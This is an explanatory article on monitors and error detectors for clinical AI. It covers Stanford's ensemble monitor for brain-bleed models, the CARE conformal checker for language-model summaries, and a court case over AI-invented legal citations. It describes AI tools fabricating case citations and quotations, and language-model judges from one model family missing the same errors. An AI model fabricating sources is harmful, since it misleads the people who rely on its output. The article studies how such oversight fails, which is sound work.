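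The radiologist sees the result while reading the scan. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* describes it as a green, yellow or red signal. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief from the same team (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), gives an action for each confidence level. The radiologist can "proceed with certainty" when confidence is increased, take a closer look when it is similar, and seek a second opinion when it is decreased. When confidence is decreased, the original study says instead that the radiologist might set the primary model's answer aside and read the scan in the conventional way.

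### Results on 2,919 scans

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 head scans from their own institution, of which 1,315 showed a bleed.

| | Primary model correct | Primary model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The primary model was wrong on 592 scans, or 20%. Nearly all of these errors were missed bleeds. It reported no bleed on 2,076 scans and was wrong on 532 of them, while only 60 of its 843 reported bleeds were false. Its sensitivity to bleeding was therefore just 60%. (The published breakdown labels cases "ICH positive" and "ICH negative", for intracranial hemorrhage. The numbers match the dataset's totals only if those labels refer to the primary model's answers.)

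According to the study, the monitor "only failed" in the 4% of cases where all five networks agreed with a wrong answer. That figure, which is closer to 5%, is the 138 such cases as a share of all the scans, including the many that the primary model got right. The primary model made 592 errors, and the monitor gave its strongest reassurance, agreement from all five networks, for 23% of them. Of those 138 errors, 117 were missed bleeds.

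The primary model's readings were less likely to be wrong when all five other networks agreed with them. Of its negative readings, 26% were wrong overall, compared with 12% of those that all five supported. For reported bleeds, the error rate fell from 7% to 3%. Bleeds were far more common in this set of scans than in most hospital work.

### Why all six models make the same mistake

The 138 shared errors mostly involved extremely faint bleeds or features that look like blood on a CT scan, such as calcium deposits and tumours, which can also appear bright. Fang and colleagues also analysed 281 scans in detail and found that, in scans with a bleed, the volume of blood was the strongest predictor of full agreement.

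Agreement can mislead because all the models may miss the same bleed. They all detect a large bleed, so they agree. Only some detect a smaller one, which lowers the agreement and may produce a flag. If the bleed is smaller still, none of them detects it, and agreement returns to 100%. The monitor therefore works best on bleeds of medium difficulty, and it gives the same green signal for a normal brain as for a bleed too faint for any of the models to detect.

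A rough calculation suggests that the models' errors are far from independent. All five networks agreed with the primary model on 22% of its missed bleeds. If their misses were unrelated to the primary model's and to one another's, each network would have to miss about 74% of all bleeds to produce that result, because 0.74 to the fifth power is about 0.22. A network that missed that many would be useless as a monitor. It is much more likely that the networks miss fewer bleeds but tend to miss the same ones.

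Some of the overlap could come from shared training data. The manufacturer has not disclosed what data it used, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the commercial product was trained on the same competition scans as EMM. They also tested an open-source primary model, training it on one half of the competition data and the monitor on the other. The two therefore learned from different scans, but those scans came from the same group of hospitals and were labelled under the same rules. Splitting the data also does not make faint bleeds easier to detect.

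### Shared errors in other AI systems

Models with a common origin share more errors. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) compared models that outline organs and tumours on medical images, and found that models from the same release made errors in the same places more often than models from different releases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found shared errors when it tested 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so buying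 a detector from another supplier does not prove that its errors are independent.

Random choice is a lenient baseline, though, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain options. It also found confident errors shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but one of its comparisons included only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and the excess agreement in that comparison was not statistically significant.

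In medical imaging, the evidence suggests that models make the same errors partly because some cases are hard, as well as because the models have common origins. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) reports that four vision-language models all missed the same lung nodule in 50.5% of cases, compared with the 38.4% expected if their errors were independent. Visual prompts on the images cut these joint misses to between 3% and 5%, but this was still roughly 4 to 16 times the rate expected from independent errors, a larger excess than before.

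Recent general-purpose systems have the same problem. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 difficult patient cases, mainly orthopaedic, to seven systems that included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Pairs of systems had the same pass-or-fail result 74.4% of the time, modestly above the 66.8% expected by chance. Doctors chose the cases to defeat AI, so the results are a poor guide to everyday error rates. But a second opinion matters most on hard cases, and none of the systems expressed any doubt on a case it failed.

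Some cases are hard for both people and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose on a mammogram are also hard for AI. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for brain bleeds from 3,902 scans at an emergency hospital in Stockholm. The first radiologist to read the scans missed 24 of 176 bleeds. One commercial detector found 64% of all the bleeds but only three of those 24. It should have found about 15 of them if its errors were unrelated to the radiologist's. A second found 61% of all the bleeds and either three or six of the 24 (the published tables are inconsistent). The best of the three found 90% of all the bleeds and 17 of the 24.

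Even these figures may understate the overlap. Two radiologists and all three products classified 3,517 of the scans as negative, and nobody rechecked those, so a bleed that all five missed would count as a correct reading.

### What a flag is worth when bleeds are rare

As bleeds become rarer, a negative reading is more likely to be right and a reported bleed more likely to be false. Fang and colleagues resampled their scans to imitate prevalences (shares of scans that show a bleed) of 30%, 15% and 5%. They then compared the gain in accuracy from reviewing every flagged case with the rate of false alarms:

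| Prevalence | 30% | 15% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed reported: relative gain in accuracy | 4.7% | 11% | 38% |
| Bleed reported: false alarms | 0.89% | 0.45% | 0.14% |
| No bleed reported: relative gain in accuracy | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.41% |
| No bleed reported: false alarms | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The gain is relative to how often that kind of reading was right before the review. At 5% prevalence, the counts imply that about 46% of reported bleeds are real, and a 38% gain raises the share to about 63%.

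For reported bleeds, the gain is larger than the false-alarm rate in every column. For negative readings, it is about three times the false-alarm rate at 30% prevalence, roughly equal to it at 15%, and less than a third of it at 5%. (A sentence in the preprint says that the burden of false alarms did not exceed the gains at the two lower prevalences, but its own figures for 5% contradict this, and the later policy brief describes the result correctly.)

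The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because they have different denominators. The false-alarm rates fit the study's counts only if they are shares of all scans, whereas each gain concerns readings of one kind. Converting both into cases per 1,000 scans gives a fairer comparison:

| Prevalence | 30% | 15% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed reported: errors flagged | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Bleed reported: false alarms | 9 | 5 | 1 |
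| No bleed reported: errors flagged | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| No bleed reported: false alarms | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The result for negative readings holds up. At 15% prevalence a flag is about as likely to be false as true, and at 5% there are almost four false alarms for each missed bleed. The result for reported bleeds changes at 30% prevalence, where an apparent five-to-one advantage is really roughly one to one.

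The flags can be worth using even when they produce more false alarms than corrections. By Elkan's rule, at 5% prevalence they are worthwhile if a missed bleed does at least four times as much harm as a needless review. Most hospitals would surely put this ratio far higher, but they would also have to consider whether frequent false alarms make radiologists ignore the flags.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor flags few missed bleeds. At 5% prevalence, the primary model misses about 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans, and the monitor flags four of them. The published gains imply that it flags about 19% of missed bleeds at all three prevalences. In another 22%, the models fully agree. The remaining three-fifths fall into the "similar confidence" group, where the radiologist learns nothing new about the case. A looser threshold would catch more of them, and a hospital concerned about missed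 bleeds might well prefer one.

The 5% column is the closest match for an emergency department, and flags on negative readings are least productive there. The study's own count of 8,935 scans from 2024 found bleeds in 6.5% of emergency scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 34.8% of inpatient scans, and the emergency hospital in Stockholm had a rate of 4.5%. But Fang and colleagues describe 30%, 15% and 5% as close to the rates among emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, respectively. Stanford Radiology's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* accordingly says that flags on negative readings bring a net gain at the prevalence typical of emergency departments.

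The best design for the monitor also depends on how common bleeds are. Performance generally improved with more networks, up to four or five, and with more training data, up to about 10,000 scans. But when 5% of scans showed a bleed, small networks trained on 918 scans were among the best. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to their training data, in which 41% of scans showed a bleed.

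### Limits of the test and later work

The test was retrospective. No radiologist used the monitor on a patient, and the gains in accuracy come from a calculation that assumes radiologists always correct a flagged error. That assumption looks optimistic given the Stockholm figures, where the first radiologist missed 14% of bleeds, and a second look may not reveal a very faint one. Järlevi and colleagues also calculated, rather than measured, how a radiologist and an AI would perform together, but they assumed instead that the radiologist dismisses every false alarm.

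The gains are also relative to the primary model alone. A radiologist who reads every scan will catch many of the model's errors without a monitor, so the effect on final reports should be smaller. Two studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2024) give some idea of the difference. In both, AI rechecked scans that radiologists had already read. For each report that changed, radiologists would have had to look again at nine scans in one study and 157 in the other. With EMM at 5% prevalence, it takes fewer than five flags on negative readings to find one error by the primary model, but nobody knows how many of those errors would have reached a patient's report.

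Fang and colleagues appear to have chosen their thresholds on the same scans they used to report the results, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. Resampling also changes the number of bleeds but not their characteristics, so if outpatients have smaller or older bleeds than inpatients, the monitor could do worse on outpatients than the 5% column suggests.

The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in October 2025. The policy brief of May 2026 adds that performance differed by gender, age and race, and proposes that regulators consider requiring suppliers to provide monitoring as a condition of deployment. It does not mention a prospective test, and none seems to have appeared since. Stanford Radiology has announced a partnership with Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice, to develop monitoring methods, which could lead to such a test.

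The same laboratory has tried a different kind of monitor, which Carey describes in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*. It converts each scan into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from those of scans the commercial product had correctly called negative. The product had missed 206 of 567 bleeds. Treating the most distant scans as suspect raised sensitivity from 64% to 75%, or to 81% at a looser threshold, with moderately more false positives. This monitor, too, has run only on stored scans. It doesn't depend on a vote among bleed detectors, so it might catch some bleeds that EMM's networks all miss, but no one has reported a comparison on the same cases.

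### Does "increased confidence" make the monitor a safeguard?

EMM is a diagnostic aid if radiologists read every scan as carefully as before, but the team also presents it as a way to save effort. Fang and colleagues write that radiologists could feel more confident in over half of all cases and direct their attention accordingly. If flagged scans get the conventional reading, unflagged scans presumably get a less careful one. The policy brief's advice to "proceed with certainty" also suggests this. Stanford Radiology goes further and says that clinicians can have high confidence if a majority of the networks agree, although the study required all five to agree.

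To the extent that a green signal shortens the reading, the monitor becomes a safeguard for those scans. The study's counts allow an estimate of what would happen in the extreme case, where nobody read the negative scans that all five networks supported:

| Prevalence | 30% | 15% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread, per 1,000 | 396 | 462 | 506 |
| Bleeds among them | 27 | 13 | 4 |
| Share of unread scans with a bleed | 6.7% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

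At every prevalence, about 9% of all bleeds would go out unread. The study didn't measure how many of the 117 a radiologist would have found, so there is no basis for reading green scans less carefully. Some may be so faint that a radiologist would miss them too, and according to the policy brief, the monitor's failures typically involve scans that are just as challenging for radiologists. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence and lead to more misdiagnoses. They hope to reduce the problem by training future versions on artificial scans with faint bleeds and look-alikes.

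A display that showed only the red signal would keep most of the benefit and remove the explicit reassurance, though radiologists might still become less careful when no flag appears. A hospital that wants to use the green signal to save time needs evidence about its own green scans. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes an audit that records clinicians' and AI systems' errors on the same cases, repeated after every software change. The audit has to include cases on which the clinicians and AI systems all agreed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 200 green negative scans contains a missed bleed, experts would have to reread about 600 of them and find no bleeds. Based on Stanford's figures for 5% prevalence, they should expect to find about five.

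## A checker for clinical summaries with a set limit on missed errors

In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the user first decides how many missed errors are tolerable, and a calculation on labelled examples then finds a threshold that keeps to that limit. The designers of the Stanford brain-scan monitor worked in the opposite order, choosing its thresholds and then counting the errors it missed.

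CARE (Conformal Assessment for Risk Evaluation) checks summaries that a language model has written from medical records. It puts red flags on summary sentences that the records do not seem to support, and blue flags on sentences in the records that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. CARE does not edit the summary, and a clinician decides what to change.

### How calibration sets the threshold

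The red flags rely on conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) set out in *Conformal Risk Control*. It can be added to any detector that produces scores. CARE applies it in four steps:

1. **Score the sentences.** A language model, GPT-5-mini, compares each summary sentence with the source and rates it as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). It does this five times, and the average is the sentence's support score. A low score is suspicious.
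2. **Label a calibration set.** This is a sample of summaries in which someone has marked the errors. Here a larger model, GPT-5, marked them.
3. **Define the loss.** A summary has a loss of 1 if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence without a flag, and 0 otherwise.
4. **Choose the threshold.** CARE flags every sentence that scores at or below the threshold, so a higher threshold means more flags and fewer misses. The software picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

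(calibration summaries with a missed hallucination + 1) ÷ (calibration summaries + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1 on top treats the next, unseen summary as if it will contain a miss.

Suppose a hospital has 19 labelled summaries of 20 sentences each and sets a limit of 15%. Seven of the summaries contain hallucinations. To catch everything in a summary, the threshold has to reach the highest-scoring hallucination in it. In the seven faulty summaries, those highest scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. (All these numbers are invented, as are the flag counts below.)

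| Threshold | Summaries with a missed hallucination | (Missed + 1) ÷ 20 | Sentences flagged, out of 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 20% | 30 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 15% | 38 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 65 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 380 |

The software would choose a threshold of 0.6. A 10% limit would require a threshold of 0.8, which would add 27 flags. A 5% limit would require flagging every sentence, because GPT-5-mini gave one hallucination the maximum score and no threshold can separate it from the correct sentences.

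The calculation works if the labelled summaries and the next one are exchangeable, meaning they could equally well have arrived in any order. The next summary is then no more likely to be a bad case than any other. The loss must also never rise when the threshold does. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this second condition the average loss can exceed the limit by a wide margin.

The correction makes little difference when there is plenty of data. For 350 calibration summaries and a 15% limit, the formula allows 51 summaries with a miss, while a plain count would allow 52. Most of the benefit therefore comes from labelling local examples and measuring the misses.

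### What "violation" means

Bedi and colleagues use "violation" for the average loss on test documents, whether or not it exceeds the limit, so a violation of 12% is within a 15% limit. For hallucinations, the violation is the share of test documents that contain at least one unflagged hallucination. For omissions, it is the share of a document's true omissions that CARE fails to flag, averaged over all documents, with a document that has no omissions counted as zero.

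Violation is the share of all documents, including those without hallucinations, in which the detector misses a hallucination. It is easy to confuse with the share of errors that the detector misses. In the invented example, two of the seven faulty summaries (29%) still contained a missed hallucination, although the limit was 15%. If fewer than 15% of a hospital's summaries contained hallucinations, a detector that never flagged anything would meet the limit. A buyer therefore also needs to know the detector's sensitivity.

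Omissions require a more complex procedure because each source sentence has two scores, for importance and for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. CARE flags the sentence only if both are high enough. The software tests pairs of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with those that produce the most flags, and stops at the first pair that fails a statistical test. It then uses the passing pair that produces the fewest flags. This gives 95% confidence that the average loss is within the limit.

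When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold alone and added the second condition afterwards, the violation rate rose to between 19% and 50%. A hospital that later hides some flags to save staff time would lose the guarantee in the same way.

### Results at a 15% limit

The tests covered five kinds of document, with Llama 3.3 70B as the primary model. The figures are averages over 100 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test documents.

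| Source of the summary | Hallucination violation | Summary sentences flagged | Omission violation | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 14% | 5.7% | 29% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 12.5% | 14% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Radiology findings | 5.7% | 24% | 2.0% | 26% |
| All notes from an admission | 12.8% | 23% | 9.1% | 66% |
| Research articles | 6.8% | 8% | 7.4% | 72% |

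CARE stayed within the limit everywhere. It flagged 83% to 95% of the hallucinated sentences, and the published rates imply that between about a fifth and a half of its red flags were correct. The blue flags are much less useful on long documents, because a clinician who has to read two-thirds of the source might as well read all of it. Even then, CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

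### Comparison with uncalibrated detectors

Many users leave a detector at its default threshold of 0.5. Bedi and colleagues compared this default with calibration in seven combinations of dataset and detector. Besides GPT-5-mini, they used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies another, and AlignScore, a classifier that measures how well a claim matches a source.

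| Dataset | Detector | Violation, default → calibrated | Sentences flagged, default → calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | GPT-5-mini | 18.3% → 12.2% | 12% → 14% |
| Conversations | NLI model | 18.8% → 15.9% | 43% → 48% |
| Conversations | AlignScore | 19.6% → 14.8% | 56% → 66% |
| Hospital stays | GPT-5-mini | 16.7% → 12.5% | 11% → 14% |
| Radiology | GPT-5-mini | 5.7% → 5.7% | 24% → 24% |
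| Radiology | NLI model | 6.1% → 13.6% | 58% → 40% |
| Radiology | AlignScore | 15.8% → 15.0% | 33% → 35% |

With the default threshold, the share of missed errors exceeded the 15% limit in five of the seven cases, though never by more than five percentage points. In one of the other two, the NLI model met the limit only by flagging 58% of the sentences in radiology summaries. Calibration lowered the model's threshold and removed almost a third of those flags.

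Developers also commonly choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. Bedi and colleagues tested this approach with three inexpensive detectors on all five datasets, for hallucinations and omissions separately. The violation rate exceeded 15% in 22 of the 30 cases and reached 71% in the worst. After calibration, the rate was between 9.7% and 15.9% for hallucinations and no higher than 10.3% for omissions. The four results at or just over the limit don't contradict the guarantee, because it applies to the average over many calibrations.

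The comparison puts F1 at a slight disadvantage, since nobody tuned those thresholds to meet a limit on missed errors. But it shows that a hospital can learn very little from a good F1 score about how many faulty summaries the checker will miss.

Calibration can't make a poor detector useful, even if the detector meets the limit. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, met the limit on both datasets it was tested on by flagging every summary sentence. AlignScore met it on radiology summaries while catching only 53% of the hallucinated sentences, because most of those summaries contained no hallucinations.

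### The price of a stricter limit

Bedi and colleagues tried limits from 5% to 50%. Average violation stayed at or below the limit each time, and stricter limits produced more flags. On conversation summaries, when the threshold was changed from the default to the calibrated one, GPT-5-mini flagged about one more sentence for every two summaries, and the share of summaries with a missed hallucination fell by six percentage points. That is about nine extra flags for each additional summary with no missed hallucinations.

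For omissions, the team compared CARE with a looser choice of thresholds that had no formal guarantee. On conversations, the looser version flagged 9.6 source sentences per document and had a violation of 15.0%. CARE flagged 15.2 sentences per document and reduced the violation to 5.7%.

### What the guarantee covers

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. A hospital calibrates only once, so its own miss rate can exceed the limit. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, on outlining polyps in images of the gut, the limit was 10% of polyp pixels missed. The miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of them. CARE's procedure for omissions is stricter on this point,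 because its 95% confidence applies to the particular thresholds the hospital ends up with.

Neither version guarantees a limit for each patient. If three-quarters of a hospital's summaries are simple and have a violation of 5%, the remaining quarter could have a violation of 45%, and the average would still be 15%. On conversations, CARE missed no omissions in most documents, but in about one in twenty it missed at least half of them.

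The guarantee also no longer holds when the documents change. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the red flags on the shorter admissions and tested them on the longer ones, the violation rate rose to 17.5%. Thresholds for omissions transferred better between datasets. Their violation rate exceeded the limit in only one of 20 cases, at 15.5%, because it had started well below the limit.

A new summarizing model also requires a new calibration. When GPT-5 replaced Llama in writing the conversation summaries, CARE still met the limit after recalibration, but it had to flag 62% of the sentences instead of 14%. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that deletes doubtful claims instead of flagging them. When they calibrated it on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to text from another model, factual accuracy could fall below the promised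 level, most of all in mathematics.

Even changing a model's settings after calibration can be enough to break the limit. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) used a related method that returns a set of possible answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time. After calibration, they changed only the numerical compression and the randomness setting, keeping the models and questions the same. On one multiple-choice test, the sets then contained the right answer only 64% of the time on average. The models were small, and similar changes did little harm on some other tests. Still, a hospital whose supplier adjusts such settings without notice would have no reason to suspect that its limit on missed errors no longer held.

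CARE compares a summary with its source, so it wouldn't flag a summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in the source. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists checked 97 original chest X-ray findings against the images and rated 30 as clinically unacceptable. The findings came from MIMIC-CXR, the database that also supplied CARE's radiology reports.

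### Whose errors does the limit count?

The limit applies to errors as the labels define them, and CARE's labels came from GPT-5. Two clinicians independently checked 46 of the documents, and CARE had flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinations they marked between them (88%). The results for conversations were worse. CARE had missed a hallucination in one of 15 summaries according to GPT-5's labels, but in three or four of them (20% or 27%) according to the clinicians' labels. The sample is tiny, but both of the clinicians' figures are above the 15% limit.

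On those conversations, GPT-5 marked only about half of the hallucinated sentences that the clinicians marked. GPT-5-mini gave full support scores to seven of the 19 sentences that GPT-5 overlooked. The two models come from the same family, and when both accept a false sentence, the error is missing from both the test results and the screen. Bedi and colleagues simulated the problem by removing labels from hallucinations that GPT-5-mini tended to accept. The true violation rate rose to 27% on the admission notes, although the calibration still appeared to meet the 15% limit.

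*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were unreliable judges of hallucinations. Six language models summarized the Russian-language records of 30 patients who had had abdominal CT scans. Eighteen radiologists, working in groups of three, agreed on a rating for each of the 180 summaries, and six other language-model configurations judged the same summaries. Borisov and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W was between 0.37 and 0.55 for whether a summary contained a hallucination, compared with up to 0.76 for whether it was relevant. If each figure compares one judge with the radiologists' joint rating, agreement was weaker than the figures suggest, because two unrelated sets of ratings give a W of about 0.5.

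The judges missed some errors and flagged some correct statements. One accepted a statement that a patient abused alcohol, although the record did not say so. Another reported that a chest X-ray from April 2025 was missing from the source when it was there. A third rejected "non-small cell lung cancer" because the record said squamous cell carcinoma, which is a type of non-small cell lung cancer. Borisov and colleagues advise against using language models to look for hallucinations in medical text.

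That advice may be too broad. Their judges were medium-sized models that could run on two consumer graphics cards, and each gave one verdict on a whole summary, whereas CARE scores each sentence five times. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, got a better result with GPT-5. On 105 summaries, the model agreed with two radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other (a macro-F1 of 0.55 to 0.56, compared with 0.53 between the radiologists).

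This is a low standard, though, and it suggests some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. CARE's two clinicians disagreed on whether six of 16 hospital-stay summaries contained any hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) points out that a judge told to reject everything the source does not state will also reject legitimate medical inferences, as happened with the lung cancer. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since agreement on completeness is weak evidence of agreement on safety.

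Calibration makes a weaker judge flag more, but only if the labels are right. If clinicians supply the labels, a judge that often disagrees with them must flag a lot to meet the limit, and the hospital will notice. If another language model supplies the labels, the limit applies only to disagreements between the two models. A hospital could avoid this by having its own clinicians label the calibration set. In CARE's tests on omissions, 50 to 100 documents were enough to bring the number of flags close to its final level.

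### Is a stated limit enough for a safeguard?

Bedi and colleagues present CARE as a tool for targeted review, which could mean either a diagnostic aid or a safeguard. In their worked example, a clinician reads six of 33 summary sentences and six of 38 conversation turns "rather than the full encounter", so CARE would be a safeguard for everything the clinician skipped.

A stated limit helps meet the auditability requirement for a safeguard by giving the hospital a number to check against. It does not make the detector independent of the model that labelled the data. A 15% limit also allows as many as 150 of every 1,000 summaries to enter patients' records with a hallucination that nobody had been told to check. To meet the same limit by withholding suspect summaries altogether, the software had to reject between 28% and 84% of summaries, depending on the dataset and the rule.

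A small trial with clinicians supports using CARE as an aid. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, reviewed 75 summaries, about half of them with flags. Without flags, they found 50% of the omissions. In the reviews with flags, an earlier version of CARE flagged 57%, and the flags and the clinicians together covered 79% in the same amount of time. Clinicians who read only the flagged sentences would have missed the 22% they found on their own. However, the 79% includes flagged omissions that the clinicians may have ignored, and an automated check found no difference between reviews with and without flags in how many omissions remained after editing.

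A 15% limit is therefore far too loose for a hospital that wants to let clinicians skip unflagged text, and the hospital would have to base its limit on clinicians' labels. Bedi and colleagues chose 15% as a moderate example and don't recommend it for clinical use. They suggest a lower limit where missing content is harmful, as in a medication plan at discharge, and a higher one where a later reader will check the source anyway.

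The developer can show how many flags each limit produces but shouldn't choose the limit, because suppliers benefit from a tool that rarely interrupts. Managers who pay for review time have a similar interest. The choice weighs harm to patients against clinicians' time, so the clinicians responsible for the records should make it, with patients represented and within regulators' requirements for clinical AI. They should choose the limit using one set of labelled summaries and calibrate the checker on another, because picking the most convenient limit after seeing the results weakens the guarantee.

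They also need to decide which errors to count. CARE's loss treats all hallucinations alike, so an invented drug dose would count no more than either of the two in its worked example, an instruction to monitor blood pressure and a remark that a nurse would review the patient's medications. The method allows heavier weights for serious errors, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated weights. A hospital could instead set a separate limit for missed drug-dose errors. At a 1% limit, the formula would require at least 99 labelled summaries, and with exactly 99, the threshold would have to catch every wrong dose in them.

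## A lawyer who let AI programs check his citations

American federal courts expect lawyers to have read the cases they cite, so a lawyer cannot decide how many missed errors to tolerate in a brief's citations, as a hospital can for its summaries. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the Southern District of New York applied that rule to Steven Feldman, who said he had put a brief through three rounds of AI review and admitted that he had not checked the citations himself. By his own count, 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. On February 5, 2026, Failla entered judgment against his client.

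### Three filings with false citations

Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement and selling stolen goods, among other things. On June 20, 2025, Feldman asked the court to dismiss the claims against one of the sellers, Affable Avenue. Two days later Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of errors in the brief. According to the list, at least 13 of the brief's 60 citations were to cases that did not exist, and eight others were to real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them.

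Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his written response, Feldman attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, an earlier case about invented citations, but the words came from a law firm's article about that case. In an order of July 18, Failla (2025) called Feldman's original errors a series of deliberate choices and told him that he had to be able to verify a case without AI tools. Three weeks later, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another case that did not exist.

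### Two accounts of the automated checks

Feldman first explained the errors in an email to MacMull in June. He wrote that he had collected some of the cases months earlier through Casetext, a research service he could no longer access. He had then formatted and cross-checked the citations with other tools, including vLex, a legal research platform with some AI features. He said these tools could not verify citations to Westlaw, a commercial database that holds many decisions missing from the printed law reports, and "did not flag the inaccuracies". On this account, the false citations were already in the brief when he used the tools to check it.

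He gave a different account under oath in August. He said he had found cases through vLex, Google Scholar and Google, run some of his arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then run it through AI again. He surmised that the software had introduced the false citations somewhere in that process and that he had mistaken them for corrections.

The two accounts describe different failures. In the first, an error detector misses an error. In the second, the program also changes the text, and each change needs its own check. Running another program afterwards doesn't solve this if that program can also make changes, because nobody has checked the last program's changes. Both failures could have occurred in the same brief, but Feldman offered no way to tell which citations went wrong at which stage.

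### What the judge believed

Failla accepted only Feldman's claim that the false citations were AI hallucinations. She did not find his story about the automated check credible, largely because it was incoherent. By the end of the hearing, she still could not tell whether the AI had invented the cases during drafting or a later check, or whether Feldman had picked up a wrong citation elsewhere. She concluded that he had used AI to generate nonexistent citations and misattributed quotations, and had never properly verified them.

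Failla also rejected Feldman's account of the other two filings. Feldman said he had written the July response himself and used NotebookLM, a Google AI tool, only to confirm that it matched his information. Failla found that AI had generated the false quotation from the start. Feldman claimed that he had listed every case for the reply brief in a spreadsheet and downloaded each one, and he blamed the false citation on a slip during a final check. Failla found that AI had produced that citation too.

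Failla held that even if Feldman's account had been entirely true, he would have broken the rules by submitting cases without reading them, so the ruling doesn't depend on these findings about the software.

### Why a lawyer has to read the cases

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer must have reached that conclusion "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Taken alone, those words might allow an automated check, because a lawyer could argue that using a program was a reasonable inquiry if the program were accurate enough.

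In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled out that argument for the federal courts in New York. The lawyer, Jae Lee, had filed a reply brief that cited only two decisions, one of which ChatGPT had made up. Lee had not tried to confirm that it existed. The judges referred Lee to the court's disciplinary panel and held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on, adding that they could "think of no other way" to make sure that an argument rests on existing law.

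That may be too strong as a statement about whether cases exist, because a program can check this by looking up each citation in a complete database, without anyone reading the decision. But a lawyer certifies more than that the cases exist. Feldman's first brief attributed fabricated quotations to eight real cases, so a perfect test of existence would have passed all eight. Even an accurate quotation can come from a decision that goes against the lawyer's argument.

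The duty is also personal. Justice Antonin Scalia (1989), in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, wrote for the Supreme Court that a lawyer who signs a filing cannot leave its verification to a partner or "some trusted subordinate". Failla did not cite that decision, which interpreted an older wording of the rule, but its reasoning easily extends to software. If a lawyer can't delegate the check to another lawyer, it is hard to see how they could delegate it to a program. According to Mondaq's *California appellate courts remind practitioners to avoid citing AI hallucinations*, California's appeal courts hold that lawyers may not delegate the checking of AI-generated authorities to any form of technology.

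These courts allow an error detector as a diagnostic aid for checking cited cases, but not as a safeguard. Failla wrote that she does not oppose the use of AI in legal research and writing. A lawyer may run any number of programs, but must still read the cases that none of them flagged. When Feldman pleaded lack of time, Failla replied that he should not have cited what he could not verify.

### Why the client lost the case

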